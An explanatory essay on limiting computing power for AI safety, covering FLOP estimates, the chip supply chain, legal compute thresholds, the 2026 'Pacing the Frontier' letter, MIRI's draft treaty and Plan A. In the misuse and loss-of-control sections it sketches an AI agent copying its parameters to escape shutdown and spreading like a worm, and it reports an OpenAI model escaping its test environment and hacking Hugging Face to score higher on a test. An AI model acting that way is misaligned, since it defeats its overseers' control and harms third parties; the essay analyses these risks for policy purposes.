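# Limiting Computing Power for AI Safety, and Whether It Would Restrict Malicious People More Than AI Systems

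## Computing power, AI chips and the two dangers at issue

Modern AI systems run on large numbers of specialised processors, and only a few companies can buy or rent enough of them to train the most capable systems. For that reason, some researchers and campaigners who worry about where AI is heading propose limiting computing power, or "compute". They disagree about whether to limit the size of the largest training runs, the world's output of chips, or who can buy them. One argument for such limits is that scarce compute would hinder people who want to do harm with AI more than it would hinder a dangerous AI system, and that harm from people is the nearer danger. Whether that is right depends largely on quantities, so this section begins with how engineers measure compute and where the chips come from.

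### Measuring compute

Engineers measure compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication. Engineers measure a training run by the total FLOP it uses and a chip's speed by the FLOP it can perform per second.

A language model such as the one behind ChatGPT is a neural network, which is essentially a very long formula with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. It processes text as tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. During training, computers run the formula over a huge amount of text, compare its prediction for each next token with the actual token, and adjust the parameters slightly to improve the predictions. Fine-tuning is further training, usually much shorter, that adapts a finished model to a particular purpose, such as answering medical questions. Inference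 is running the trained model, which happens every time someone types a question.

Two rules of thumb give the compute for each. When a model processes one token, each parameter enters into roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Training needs that forward calculation plus a backward one, which works out how much each parameter contributed to the error and costs about twice as much as the forward one. That brings the total to 6:

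- training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens
- inference compute ≈ 2 × parameters, for each token

OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, is a useful example because its size is public. In *The Transistor Cliff*, Constantin gives it 175 billion parameters and 300 to 400 billion training tokens. With 300 billion tokens, training took 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Running the model takes 2 × 175 billion, or 350 billion FLOP, per token, which is about 3.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP for a thousand-token answer. The compute used to train GPT-3 could therefore generate about 900 million answers of that length.

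Both rules are approximations. Many newer models use only part of their network for any one token, so the count should include only the parameters in use. Models that reason at length before answering write far more tokens per question than GPT-3 did, which increases the computation needed for inference without changing the rule.

Constantin estimates the FLOP used in a training run by multiplying the training time, the number of processors, their peak speed, and the share of the time they spend calculating, which is usually between 30 and 75 per cent. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has a peak speed of roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at the number format common in training. At 40 per cent use, a single H100 would need about 25 years to train GPT-3, and a thousand would need nine days. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the scientific evidence,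 puts the largest training runs of 2025 at probably more than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to a summary by the legal blog Inside Privacy. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP is about 300 times the size of GPT-3's and would take 30,000 H100s a little over three months.

Developers use their chips for more than final training runs. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about equally between inference and research and development. In 2024, most of the company's research and development compute went to experiments rather than to the final training of models. Inference probably takes a larger share across the whole industry. Sastry, Heim and colleagues argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that it already used the majority of AI compute, because services such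 as search and translation answer billions of users.

The effect of a limit on compute also depends on who holds a model's trained parameters. Most leading American developers keep them on their own or rented servers and sell access. Developers of open-weight models publish them, so anyone can download and run a model, or fine-tune it, without paying for the original training. Fine-tuning can cost very little. Constantin cites Alpaca, a small language model from 2023 with 7 billion parameters, which took three hours and less than $100 to fine-tune from an existing model.

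### From lithography machine to data centre

An AI chip is a processor that performs many multiplications in parallel. Factories make it from a silicon wafer, using lithography machines that print patterns with light. According to the 2025 annual report of ASML, the Dutch maker of these machines, the factory deposits a thin layer of material on the wafer, coats it with a light-sensitive film, projects a pattern onto the film, develops it, and etches away the material left exposed. The factory repeats these steps for every layer of the chip, and turning a wafer into finished chips can take up to six months.

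The difficulty is printing small enough features. The smallest feature a machine can print is k₁ × λ ÷ NA, where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA describes how well the optics gather it, and k₁ covers everything else engineers can do to sharpen the result. Older deep-ultraviolet machines use light of 193 nanometres and, at best, an NA of 1.35. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometres and an NA of 0.33, so they print features about 3.5 times finer for the same k₁. Chipmakers can partly close this gap with the older machines by exposing each layer several times, but that adds steps, cost and defects.

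ASML is the only company that makes EUV machines, and it makes very few. It recorded sales of 48 in 2025 and 44 in 2024. Ars Technica's *Top chipmakers embrace ASML’s $400M machines, agree to crucial chipmaking change* (2026) reports that the newest type costs up to $400 million.

China is trying to build its own EUV lithography machines. The Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex has shown a prototype EUV light source and promises a commercial product in three to five years. Specialists interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) say the light source falls far short of what production needs, and they doubt that China can develop a viable machine within a decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, recalled that China had earlier announced an older type of lithography machine, and had yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production. *Chinese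 chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) also describes a Chinese EUV prototype that has produced no chips. ASML's monopoly looks safe for some years, though this forecast is uncertain because China's programme is at least partly secret.

The machines go to fabs, the factories that make chips. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Semiconductors* gives a 2023 estimate of as much as $20 billion for a leading fab, including the research behind its processes. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) dominates this stage, with 72.5 per cent of the contract chipmaking market in the second quarter of 2026, ahead of Samsung with 5.9 per cent and China's SMIC with 5.4 per cent, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). These shares cover all kinds of chips, including the power controllers in televisions. They probably understate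 TSMC's dominance in AI processors, which need its most advanced production lines; SMIC's recent growth came mostly from consumer electronics and from the simpler chips used alongside AI processors.

Most firms that put their name on AI chips own no chip factories. They design the chips and pay TSMC or a competitor to make them. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* puts Nvidia's share of the AI compute shipped by the main suppliers in the last quarter of 2025 at about 65.5 per cent, Google's at about 22, AMD's and Amazon's at about 5 each, and Huawei's at 3.

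Because the chips differ in speed, such comparisons need a common unit, usually the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines it as a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations divided by that of an H100, so a million of Google's latest chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as 2.3 million. The measure is based on specifications on paper. Few companies disclose exact sales, so the high end of most of the estimates is about twice the low end.

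Finally, the chips go into data centres. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Google alone holds about a quarter of the AI compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. Owners and users are often different companies. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, rent nearly all their hardware. Epoch AI estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic about 1.2 million. It also finds that most AI compute probably goes to users other than the top laboratories. A cut in the total supply would therefore affect many users who don't train frontier models.

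### Why chips are easier to control than ideas

A government that wants to influence AI could act on any of its ingredients. Sastry and colleagues compared these ingredients on four properties: whether an outsider can detect the ingredient, whether its holder can keep others from using it, whether it is measurable, and whether few suppliers provide it. Their ratings below are judgements rather than measurements.

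| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to detect | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Easy to withhold | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Easy to measure | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Few suppliers | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Computing power is easier to restrict than algorithms, mostly for physical reasons. Frontier training needs thousands of chips in one place, along with cooling equipment and a power supply that is hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2023 only about 140 data centres worldwide were in the size class that trained GPT-4. Whoever has a chip can switch it off, and while one person is using it, nobody else can. Anyone can copy a published algorithm for free, and any number of people can use it at once. The United States government, for example, tried and failed to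 restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s.

Aguirre (2025), in *How to not build AGI*, draws the same contrast between hardware and software and likens large amounts of compute to enriched uranium, which is also scarce, expensive and hard to produce. The comparison fits production better than use, because highly enriched uranium has few civilian purposes, whereas the processors that train a frontier model also translate web pages and help design drugs. A limit on chips would therefore affect many more people it isn't aimed at.

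The case for controlling chips is also weaker for small deployments, because a single copy of a finished model needs little hardware. Sastry and colleagues accept that controlling compute will work less well in these cases, especially when the model's parameters are freely available. Chip manufacturing may also become less concentrated. Ansari (2026) warns in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the period in which a few firms control production is shrinking, and that the technical means for verifying an international agreement may take about that long to develop.

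### Misuse and loss of control

Misuse is harm that people cause deliberately with an AI system. Suppose a man with a grudge and no training in microbiology wants to grow a dangerous bacterium. He finds a model that will answer his questions and correct his mistakes, and he succeeds where he would otherwise have given up. The system has done what its user wanted. A malicious actor may also be a criminal group or a state.

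Loss of control occurs when an AI system pursues goals its operators do not want and they cannot stop it. Suppose a company sets an AI agent to work on the company's research software, and training has given the agent a goal that nobody intended. The agent copies its parameters to servers elsewhere, and the copy keeps running after the company shuts down the original. Sastry and colleagues describe a similar possibility, in which a model spreads through networks like a computer worm. They add that the danger may be greater inside an AI company, where a model can more easily reach private code and its own parameters.

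Official documents now use this distinction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats malicious use as one class of risk and puts loss of control under malfunctions, alongside ordinary unreliability. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that California's Senate Bill 53 counts loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that frontier developers must deal with. Some cases belong to both classes. For example, a person might release an agent with orders to spread and earn money, then find that it no longer obeys. A limit on compute could matter either during the initial misuse or after the person loses control.

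### Limiting the amount, the holders or the uses

Proposals called compute limits differ in what they restrict. Some limit how much compute exists, for instance by capping chip production. Others limit who has it, as with export licensing that keeps chips from certain countries while production continues. Still others limit what people use it for. A ban on training runs above a certain number of FLOP, for example, still allows people to use the same chips to run a chatbot.

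Restrictions on production, possession and use also differ in what the authorities must monitor. Restricting production requires inspectors to watch a small number of chip factories. Restricting possession requires them to follow each chip after its sale, through resellers and rental contracts. Restricting use is the most demanding, because somebody has to know what a data centre is calculating. Ansari finds that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical means of checking them.

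How much does each kind of limit reduce each of the two dangers, and how much does it burden other users of computing power?

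## How the idea of limiting computing power developed

The earliest proposals to limit computing power aimed to stop anyone from building advanced AI. Governments later adopted parts of the idea for other purposes, mainly to watch for models that could help people do harm and to stay ahead of China. In 2026 people revived the original aim in a milder form, asking for delay, and this time they included staff and chief executives of AI companies.

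### Starving AI of processors

Anthony Berglas, a computer scientist, proposed in about 2009 that governments make it illegal to produce faster computers. He thought that as the field neared human-level AI, a small team of clever programmers anywhere in the world could take the last step. Faster chips, however, need large investments, very precise machinery and specialists in everything from ultra-pure silicon to circuit design, so nobody can make them in a garage. Berglas argued that a ban on making them would "starve any Artificial Intelligence of computing power". He also wanted to destroy existing processors.

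Berglas cited the control of nuclear fuel as a precedent. He argued that building an atomic bomb is fairly easy for someone who already has enough plutonium, but that making plutonium is very hard, and governments have kept reasonably good control of it. He later gave up the proposal. Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy, who surveyed ideas for making AI safe, reported that he no longer believed anyone could effectively restrict hardware or otherwise prevent artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the full range of human mental abilities.

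Gwern Branwen (2012), in *Slowing Moore’s Law*, arrived at the same weak point before learning of Berglas's paper. Moore's law is the observation that chipmakers fit about twice as many transistors on a chip every two years, which for decades made computing steadily cheaper. Branwen argued in four steps:

1. The pace of Moore's law affects which kinds of software people can build, including AI.
2. The world's advanced chips come from very few factories.
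3. Those factories are highly vulnerable to states, though not to small groups such as terrorists.
4. A state or coalition could therefore slow Moore's law by regulating or attacking the fabs.

Branwen discussed delaying whole brain emulation, which means copying a human brain in enough detail to run it as a program. Estimates of the computing speed required ranged from 10¹⁸ to 10⁴³ FLOP per second, depending on how much biological detail the program had to include. If the trends of the time continued, supercomputers would reach the lower speed in 2019 and the higher one in 2111. AI designed from scratch might need far less computing power if people found good enough algorithms. Slower chips would therefore delay emulation more than designed AI and make designed AI more likely to come first. Berglas had wanted much the same restriction to prevent designed AI.

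AI has not developed as Branwen's comparison assumed. GPT-3 and its successors don't use brain scans, but they became capable largely because developers trained them with more and more computation. So the evidence about fabs is more relevant to today's AI than to the technology Branwen had in mind.

Much of Branwen's essay presents that evidence. A new chip factory cost about $1.5 billion in 1998, $3 billion in 2007 and $5 billion by 2010. Twenty manufacturers could make chips at the old 130-nanometre standard, but only five could at 22 or 20 nanometres. In December 2010, a voltage dip of about 0.07 seconds at a Toshiba memory-chip factory cut the plant's output for the quarter by a fifth and the world's by 7.5 per cent. The next year, floods in Thailand hit an area that made a quarter of the world's hard drives. Branwen estimated that this set back the trend in storage prices, which had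 been halving every year, by two years.

Branwen also doubted that chipmakers could evade a ban by hiding. Unlike a methamphetamine lab, which can fit in a bathroom, a competitive fab needs tens of megawatts of power, miles of pipes for purified water and an easily recognizable building.

Branwen still did not recommend the policy. More expensive processors would harm developing countries, and slower economic growth leads to deaths. Justifying these harms would require a very solid argument, which Branwen called "a case I cannot make nor will make here". The essay considers only whether the strategy could work if somebody had good reason to adopt it.

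Branwen was pessimistic about the politics. The United States had stronger reasons to attack the Soviet nuclear programme in the 1940s than anyone has had to attack a fab, but it did not, so the chance of a military strike on fabs to delay AGI was practically nil. China was also unlikely to join an agreement, because its government depended on economic growth, distrusted international rules and claimed the same freedoms Western countries had while industrialising. One of China's leading chip designers expected to match Intel by about 2031.

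Some readers in 2012 took the essay for a defence of sabotage, and Branwen rewrote the opening to make clear that terrorism would not work. Others raised stronger objections. One reader argued that a temporary shortage is not evidence about long-run costs, because high prices attract investment, new plants open, and prices return to trend. On this view, only damage frequent enough to make fabs a bad investment would have a lasting effect. Branwen tested this against hard-drive prices. In August 2014 a dollar bought 33 gigabytes. It would have bought about 79 if the price per gigabyte had halved every year from its level after the floods, so the industry had not caught up. However, hard-drive makers had also merged until only three remained, so the floods may explain only part of the slowdown.

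Another reader thought that buyers would pay more, because incomes are so unequal that rich customers alone could support the chip industry at ten times the price. Branwen replied that the most expensive Intel processor at a large online shop cost about $1,050, which suggested a limit to what people would pay. The reader has turned out to be closer to the truth, since AI companies have paid tens of thousands of dollars for a single H100. A limit that works by making chips expensive would deter these companies less than it would deter most customers.

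The objection that has held up best concerns the comparison with nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons while the others promised not to acquire any, so the most powerful states gained from enforcing it. A halt to faster chips would disadvantage every country that joined, and each would do better by staying out while the rest complied. Branwen answered that experts had once expected nearly every country to acquire nuclear weapons, and that a country outside the agreement would have to advance the most complex manufacturing process in the world without foreign suppliers. This is a strong argument that cheating would be difficult, but it doesn't explain why the leading chipmaking countries would agree to stop.

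### A ceiling that falls

In March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of more powerful systems for six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), responded in *Time* magazine that six months was far too short. He wrote that making superhuman AI safe could reasonably take thirty years or more.

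He called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs. Governments would close the large computing clusters, track every graphics processor sold, and cap the compute anyone could use to train a system. Their militaries would get no exemption. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he wrote, other states should be willing to destroy it by airstrike.

Berglas's ban was meant to stop chips from getting faster, while Yudkowsky wanted his ceiling on training compute to fall over the years to make up for more efficient training methods. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year, a ceiling that starts at 10²⁵ FLOP must drop to about 3 × 10²³ within five years, roughly what GPT-3 used, to keep ability at the same level.

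He also ruled out using the ceiling to win a race. The United States would have to accept the same limits as China and show China that it was not seeking an advantage.

Critics replied that engineers learn to make things safe by building them and watching them fail, so they would learn little during a thirty-year halt, which would also delay medical advances that could save many lives. Supporters answered that governments could use the time to write testing requirements and build up monitoring, and that good rules in one country take years to spread to others. Neither side could point to a close precedent.

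In July 2023 a YouGov survey for the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation, found that 72 per cent of American voters wanted AI development to go more slowly and 8 per cent wanted it faster. It is much easier to want slower progress in general than to accept closed data centres or more expensive chips.

Academic researchers were meanwhile working out what governments could do with compute short of a global halt. In their 2024 paper on compute governance, Sastry, Heim and colleagues wrote that governments could use compute to see who was developing which systems, direct resources towards useful projects, and enforce rules on developers. They wanted to make AI governable, whether or not its development slowed, and treated a cap as one of many tools. They also warned that careless controls could invade privacy and concentrate power, and recommended leaving small-scale computing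 alone.

### Thresholds in law

Lawmakers adopted the least demanding part of this programme, which was to find out who was training the largest models. They used compute to decide which developers had extra duties.

| Rule | Training compute | Duty above the threshold | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶ FLOP; 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Report training, security and test results to the government | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
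| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the European Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents | Duties began to apply in August 2025; the Act set August 2026 for the start of enforcement |
| California Senate Bill 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ FLOP, including later fine-tuning | Publish safety information and report critical incidents; the largest firms must also publish a safety framework | In effect since January 2026 |

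None of these rules limits how much compute a developer may use. GPT-3 was trained with about a thirtieth of the compute set by the European threshold and would have fallen below all of the general thresholds, while the largest training runs of 2025 probably exceeded them all. A model above the European threshold is presumed to pose "systemic risk", but its developer can contest this.

The American order's lower threshold for biology shows that its drafters were thinking about misuse. A model trained on DNA or protein sequences might help someone design a dangerous virus even if it could not hold a conversation. A hundred H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed would reach the lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP in about a month, and a well-funded university laboratory could afford that much computing. The general threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP affected only large companies.

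New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier AI. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited them alongside California's in *Policy on the AI Exponential* and urged governments to have AI models tested much as aircraft are. His approach, like the three states', relies mainly on examining what developers build.

The United States has also limited computing power to compete with China. Since October 2022 it has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, chiefly to slow China's military use of AI and protect an American lead. Export licensing leaves American developers free to go as fast as they can, which is nearly the opposite of what Yudkowsky proposed.

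Some people have tried to combine the two aims. In January 2026 Amodei called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI fundamentally untenable, because authoritarian countries would carry on. But he thought democracies could gain a little time by denying those countries chips, then use part of the resulting lead to build AI more carefully. The argument depends on companies using the lead for safety even while they compete with one another.

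### Pacing the frontier

By June, Anthropic was more open to a slowdown. The company suggested in a blog post that the world might benefit from one if Anthropic's global peers agreed and somebody could enforce it, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). Critics have long accused the company of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by calling them dangerous.

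The following month, an OpenAI model broke out of its isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to score higher on an internal test. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* connects this incident with "Pacing the Frontier", a letter that employees of the leading laboratories published days later, on 28 July.

The open letter had 1,224 signatures when Mowshowitz reprinted it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Its signatories wrote that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI abilities might then grow faster than people can understand or control. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions needed for a deliberate, industry-wide change of pace.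 Fortune (2026) reported that they wanted the means to slow AI development if necessary, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the letter, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. Support was uneven. An early count that Mowshowitz quotes found 546 signatories from Anthropic (about 10 per cent of its staff), 350 from OpenAI (about 3 per cent) and 199 from Google (about 2 per cent). On the day Meta's chief scientist signed, Mark Zuckerberg, who runs the company, complained that its rivals' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

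Nate Soares of MIRI thought the signatories had been too timid. They proposed using any extra time for security measures and oversight, which he considered futile once AI systems were rapidly improving themselves. Mowshowitz also wanted stronger language but thought the vagueness was worth accepting to get so many senior signatories. People who disagreed about how great the danger was, or whether it was time to act, could all support preparing the tools.

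The letter mentions neither chips nor compute. An agreement to slow automated research would still need something inspectors could check, such as the chips that AI systems doing research must run on. A ceiling on training runs, like the one Yudkowsky proposed, would miss much of this activity, because automated researchers use compute for inference and for large numbers of experiments. The technical problem therefore looks harder in the 2026 debate than it did in 2023.

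Competition also discourages any one company from acting first. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the laboratories' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by continuing, whatever the others do, although all would prefer to stop together. The lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws still urged the companies to cooperate. In a September letter (New York State Assembly, 2026), they wrote that coordinated efforts to pace development were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

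That month, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up, though progress would still seem fast. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and he listed loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption among the risks. For Amodei, then, slowing down had become a way to address both misuse and loss of control.

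On 30 November he followed this with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which sets out principles for legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists them as risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators with employee-like access, a speed limit to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole.

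Amodei also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, which uses very large amounts of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident prompted the decision. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend) and the security of its parameters. Better alignment reduces the risk of losing control of the model, and better security mainly keeps thieves from misusing it.

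Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The estimate comes from the group's own model of AI progress and is uncertain, but a large gap between the two figures is plausible because Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research during the delay and its competitors did not have to stop anything.

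Lifland and his colleagues also disagree with Amodei about how much time is needed. Amodei still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, while Lifland's group thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. According to Amodei, American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, so the United States could not slow down for that long alone without losing its lead. The group proposes pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and seeking an agreement with China, similar to its Plan A or a draft treaty from MIRI. If China refused, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without falling behind.

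OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published a different proposal on the same day as Amodei's second essay. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they want laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. Their suggested measure is perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones, so lower numbers mean better predictions.

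Perplexity tends to fall predictably as developers add training compute, so limiting how low it can go is similar to capping compute. An advantage over a fixed FLOP limit is that the perplexity limit still applies at the same point if a better method halves the compute needed to reach a given perplexity. But later training can make a model much better at carrying out tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Inspectors would also have to test the model itself, whereas they can count chips from outside. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Montreal, is among those who argue for targeting the chips.

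The employees who signed the July letter had asked the US government to lead. President Trump has rejected a slowdown, and his administration titled its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. It has therefore shown more interest in using chip controls to hold back China than to slow American developers.

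## What a cap would limit: training runs, chip supply or research use

Anyone who wants to cap computing power has to choose what to limit. Researchers at MIRI would cap the number of operations in each training run. One plan from the AI Futures Project would track nearly every AI chip in the world, and another would limit the share of a company's chips used to develop more capable AI. Other people would stop chips from getting faster. The choice also determines whether people could keep using existing models.

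### A ceiling on each training run

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) sets out a draft treaty written for MIRI. For legal purposes, it defines superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and form its first Executive Council, with a technical body beneath it to run inspections. Each member state would have to obey the limits and enforce them on everyone within its borders.

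The draft sets these limits:

- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without asking.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer needs approval beforehand, and inspectors may monitor the run.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, the treaty bans training.
- For models that existed before the treaty, it bans further training above 10²³ FLOP.

The treaty counts fine-tuning as training, along with reinforcement learning, which improves a model by rewarding good outputs. It uses the actual number of operations or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher, so developers could not lower their count by switching to a number format of unusual size.

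The 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling is about three times the compute that trained GPT-3 and less than a hundredth of the largest runs of 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the ceiling. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because better methods will make future models of the same size more capable. They would rather limit abilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

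A company that wanted to train a model with 5 × 10²³ FLOP would first submit all its training code and an estimate of the compute, and give inspectors supervised access to its data. American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre would check that the code used only methods from an approved list, and either country's inspectors could refuse approval. During training, the technical body could ask for copies of the unfinished model and order a pause if it found worrying abilities. It could also exempt uses it judged safe, such as self-driving cars or medical technology, even above the ceiling.

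A cap works only if inspectors know where the chips are. Within 120 days, governments would have to register every connected group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would have to update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before anyone moved the chips. Large data centres could stay where they were, under private ownership, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a bigger facility and use them remotely.

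The arithmetic helps explain the limit of 16 H100s. At 40 per cent of a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, one H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. At that rate, a thousand H100s perform 10²⁴ operations in roughly 29 days, while sixteen perform only about 2 × 10²³ in a year.

| Size of training run | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 18 days | 7 hours |
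| 10²³ FLOP | 6 months | 3 days |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 5 years | 29 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 500 years | 8 years |

Scher and colleagues estimate that the 10²² FLOP run would take around a week on 16 H100s, assuming the chips work at nearly full speed. Whether or not they do, someone with an unregistered cluster would need years to reach the ceiling for new models. The same person could break the 10²³ FLOP limit on retraining an existing model after about six months, without any inspection. The retraining limit would be considerably harder to enforce than the ceiling for new models, and much useful fine-tuning takes far less compute than it allows.

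If a developer trained above the limits without permission, the coalition would presume that the developer was trying to build superintelligence. Member states would begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions and could escalate to disrupting the project. Registration would also help, since chips are easier to disable when their location is known.

The treaty is designed to leave existing models in use. Monitored data centres could keep running them for customers, and Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using open-weight models already released. The ceiling would therefore keep malicious actors from getting much better models, but they could still misuse the current ones.

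Scher and colleagues argue against waiting until models are closer to being dangerous, because nobody can tell in advance when that will be. They also say that if someone trains a model that can cause a catastrophe just by running, governments will have to control inference as well, which needs much more intrusive inspection. Their plan therefore assumes that governments will stop development before such a model exists. That assumption looks weaker than it did in 2025, now that an OpenAI model has broken out of its test environment and hacked another company.

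Some critics think the plan is too permissive because it leaves chips in place, so a government that abandons the treaty could start a large training run almost immediately. Destroying the chips and the industry that makes them might give other countries a decade or more to respond. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this advantage but prefer to preserve the benefits of existing AI, and are optimistic that good verification and a willingness to enforce the treaty would be enough.

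The benefits might not last through the treaty's first years. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, argues in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical tools for checking what chips are doing are not ready. A treaty to pause training today would probably mean switching data centres off and monitoring them with inspectors and satellites until the tools were ready. Scher and colleagues would instead put inspectors inside working data centres. They estimate that secure controls built into chips are two to five years away.

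They also admit that governments do not yet want such a treaty. An American pause without China might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, might last a couple of years. The draft goes well beyond a compute cap because it also restricts research into better methods that could undermine the ceiling.

### Control of the whole supply

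*AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, July 2026) presents its recommendation, Plan A, as a story in which the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029 and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The plan covers nearly all AI chips, including those that never train a large model.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a writer who contributed to the project, explains the mechanism:

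1. The two governments take joint control of new chips. They tell the few companies that design and make AI chips to supply only licensed customers, and send inspectors to the factories.
2. They find the existing chips, starting with the large data centres and using sales records to trace the rest. The AI Futures Project estimates that governments could locate 98.5 per cent.
3. They move those chips to licensed data centres that each country's auditors can inspect. The monitoring equipment would take another one or two years to develop.
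4. They set a ceiling on how capable AI may be and raise it together, at the same rate.

The ceiling is on a model's ability rather than on the number of computing operations (FLOP) used to train it. Chip tracking lets each government check that the other is not secretly training a model above the ceiling. Companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba would continue to train models and sell access to them.

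According to *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, governments would also limit how quickly new chips and robots are deployed, auction permits for them, and pay the proceeds to citizens. Auctions favor the highest bidders, so frontier companies might be the last to run short of permits.

Plan A would limit where chips go and how fast their number grows, while still allowing a huge increase in the total. In the plan's story, a yearly payment to each citizen, tied to the amount of compute, rises from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. These figures are projections for a world with millions or billions of very capable AI workers.

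A stricter variant would rely mainly on making chips scarce. Governments would let research into better methods continue but heavily restrict the supply of chips rather than let them fill new data centres. One supporter guesses that in many cases this alone would gain 15 to 30 years. The estimate is personal, but Plan A describes the variant as a serious competitor.

Ordinary computers are harder to include in a cap. Someone could in theory train a dangerous model on consumer machines, but it would take something like 5 to 10 per cent of all the computers in the world, and no government could enlist that many secretly. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Plan A suggests two precautions if production of consumer hardware heads for about twice its current level. Governments could redesign consumer chips so that they cannot train AI, or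 introduce cap-and-trade, in which they fix the total and let manufacturers buy and sell shares of it. They could also do both, with tradable permits only for chips of the old design.

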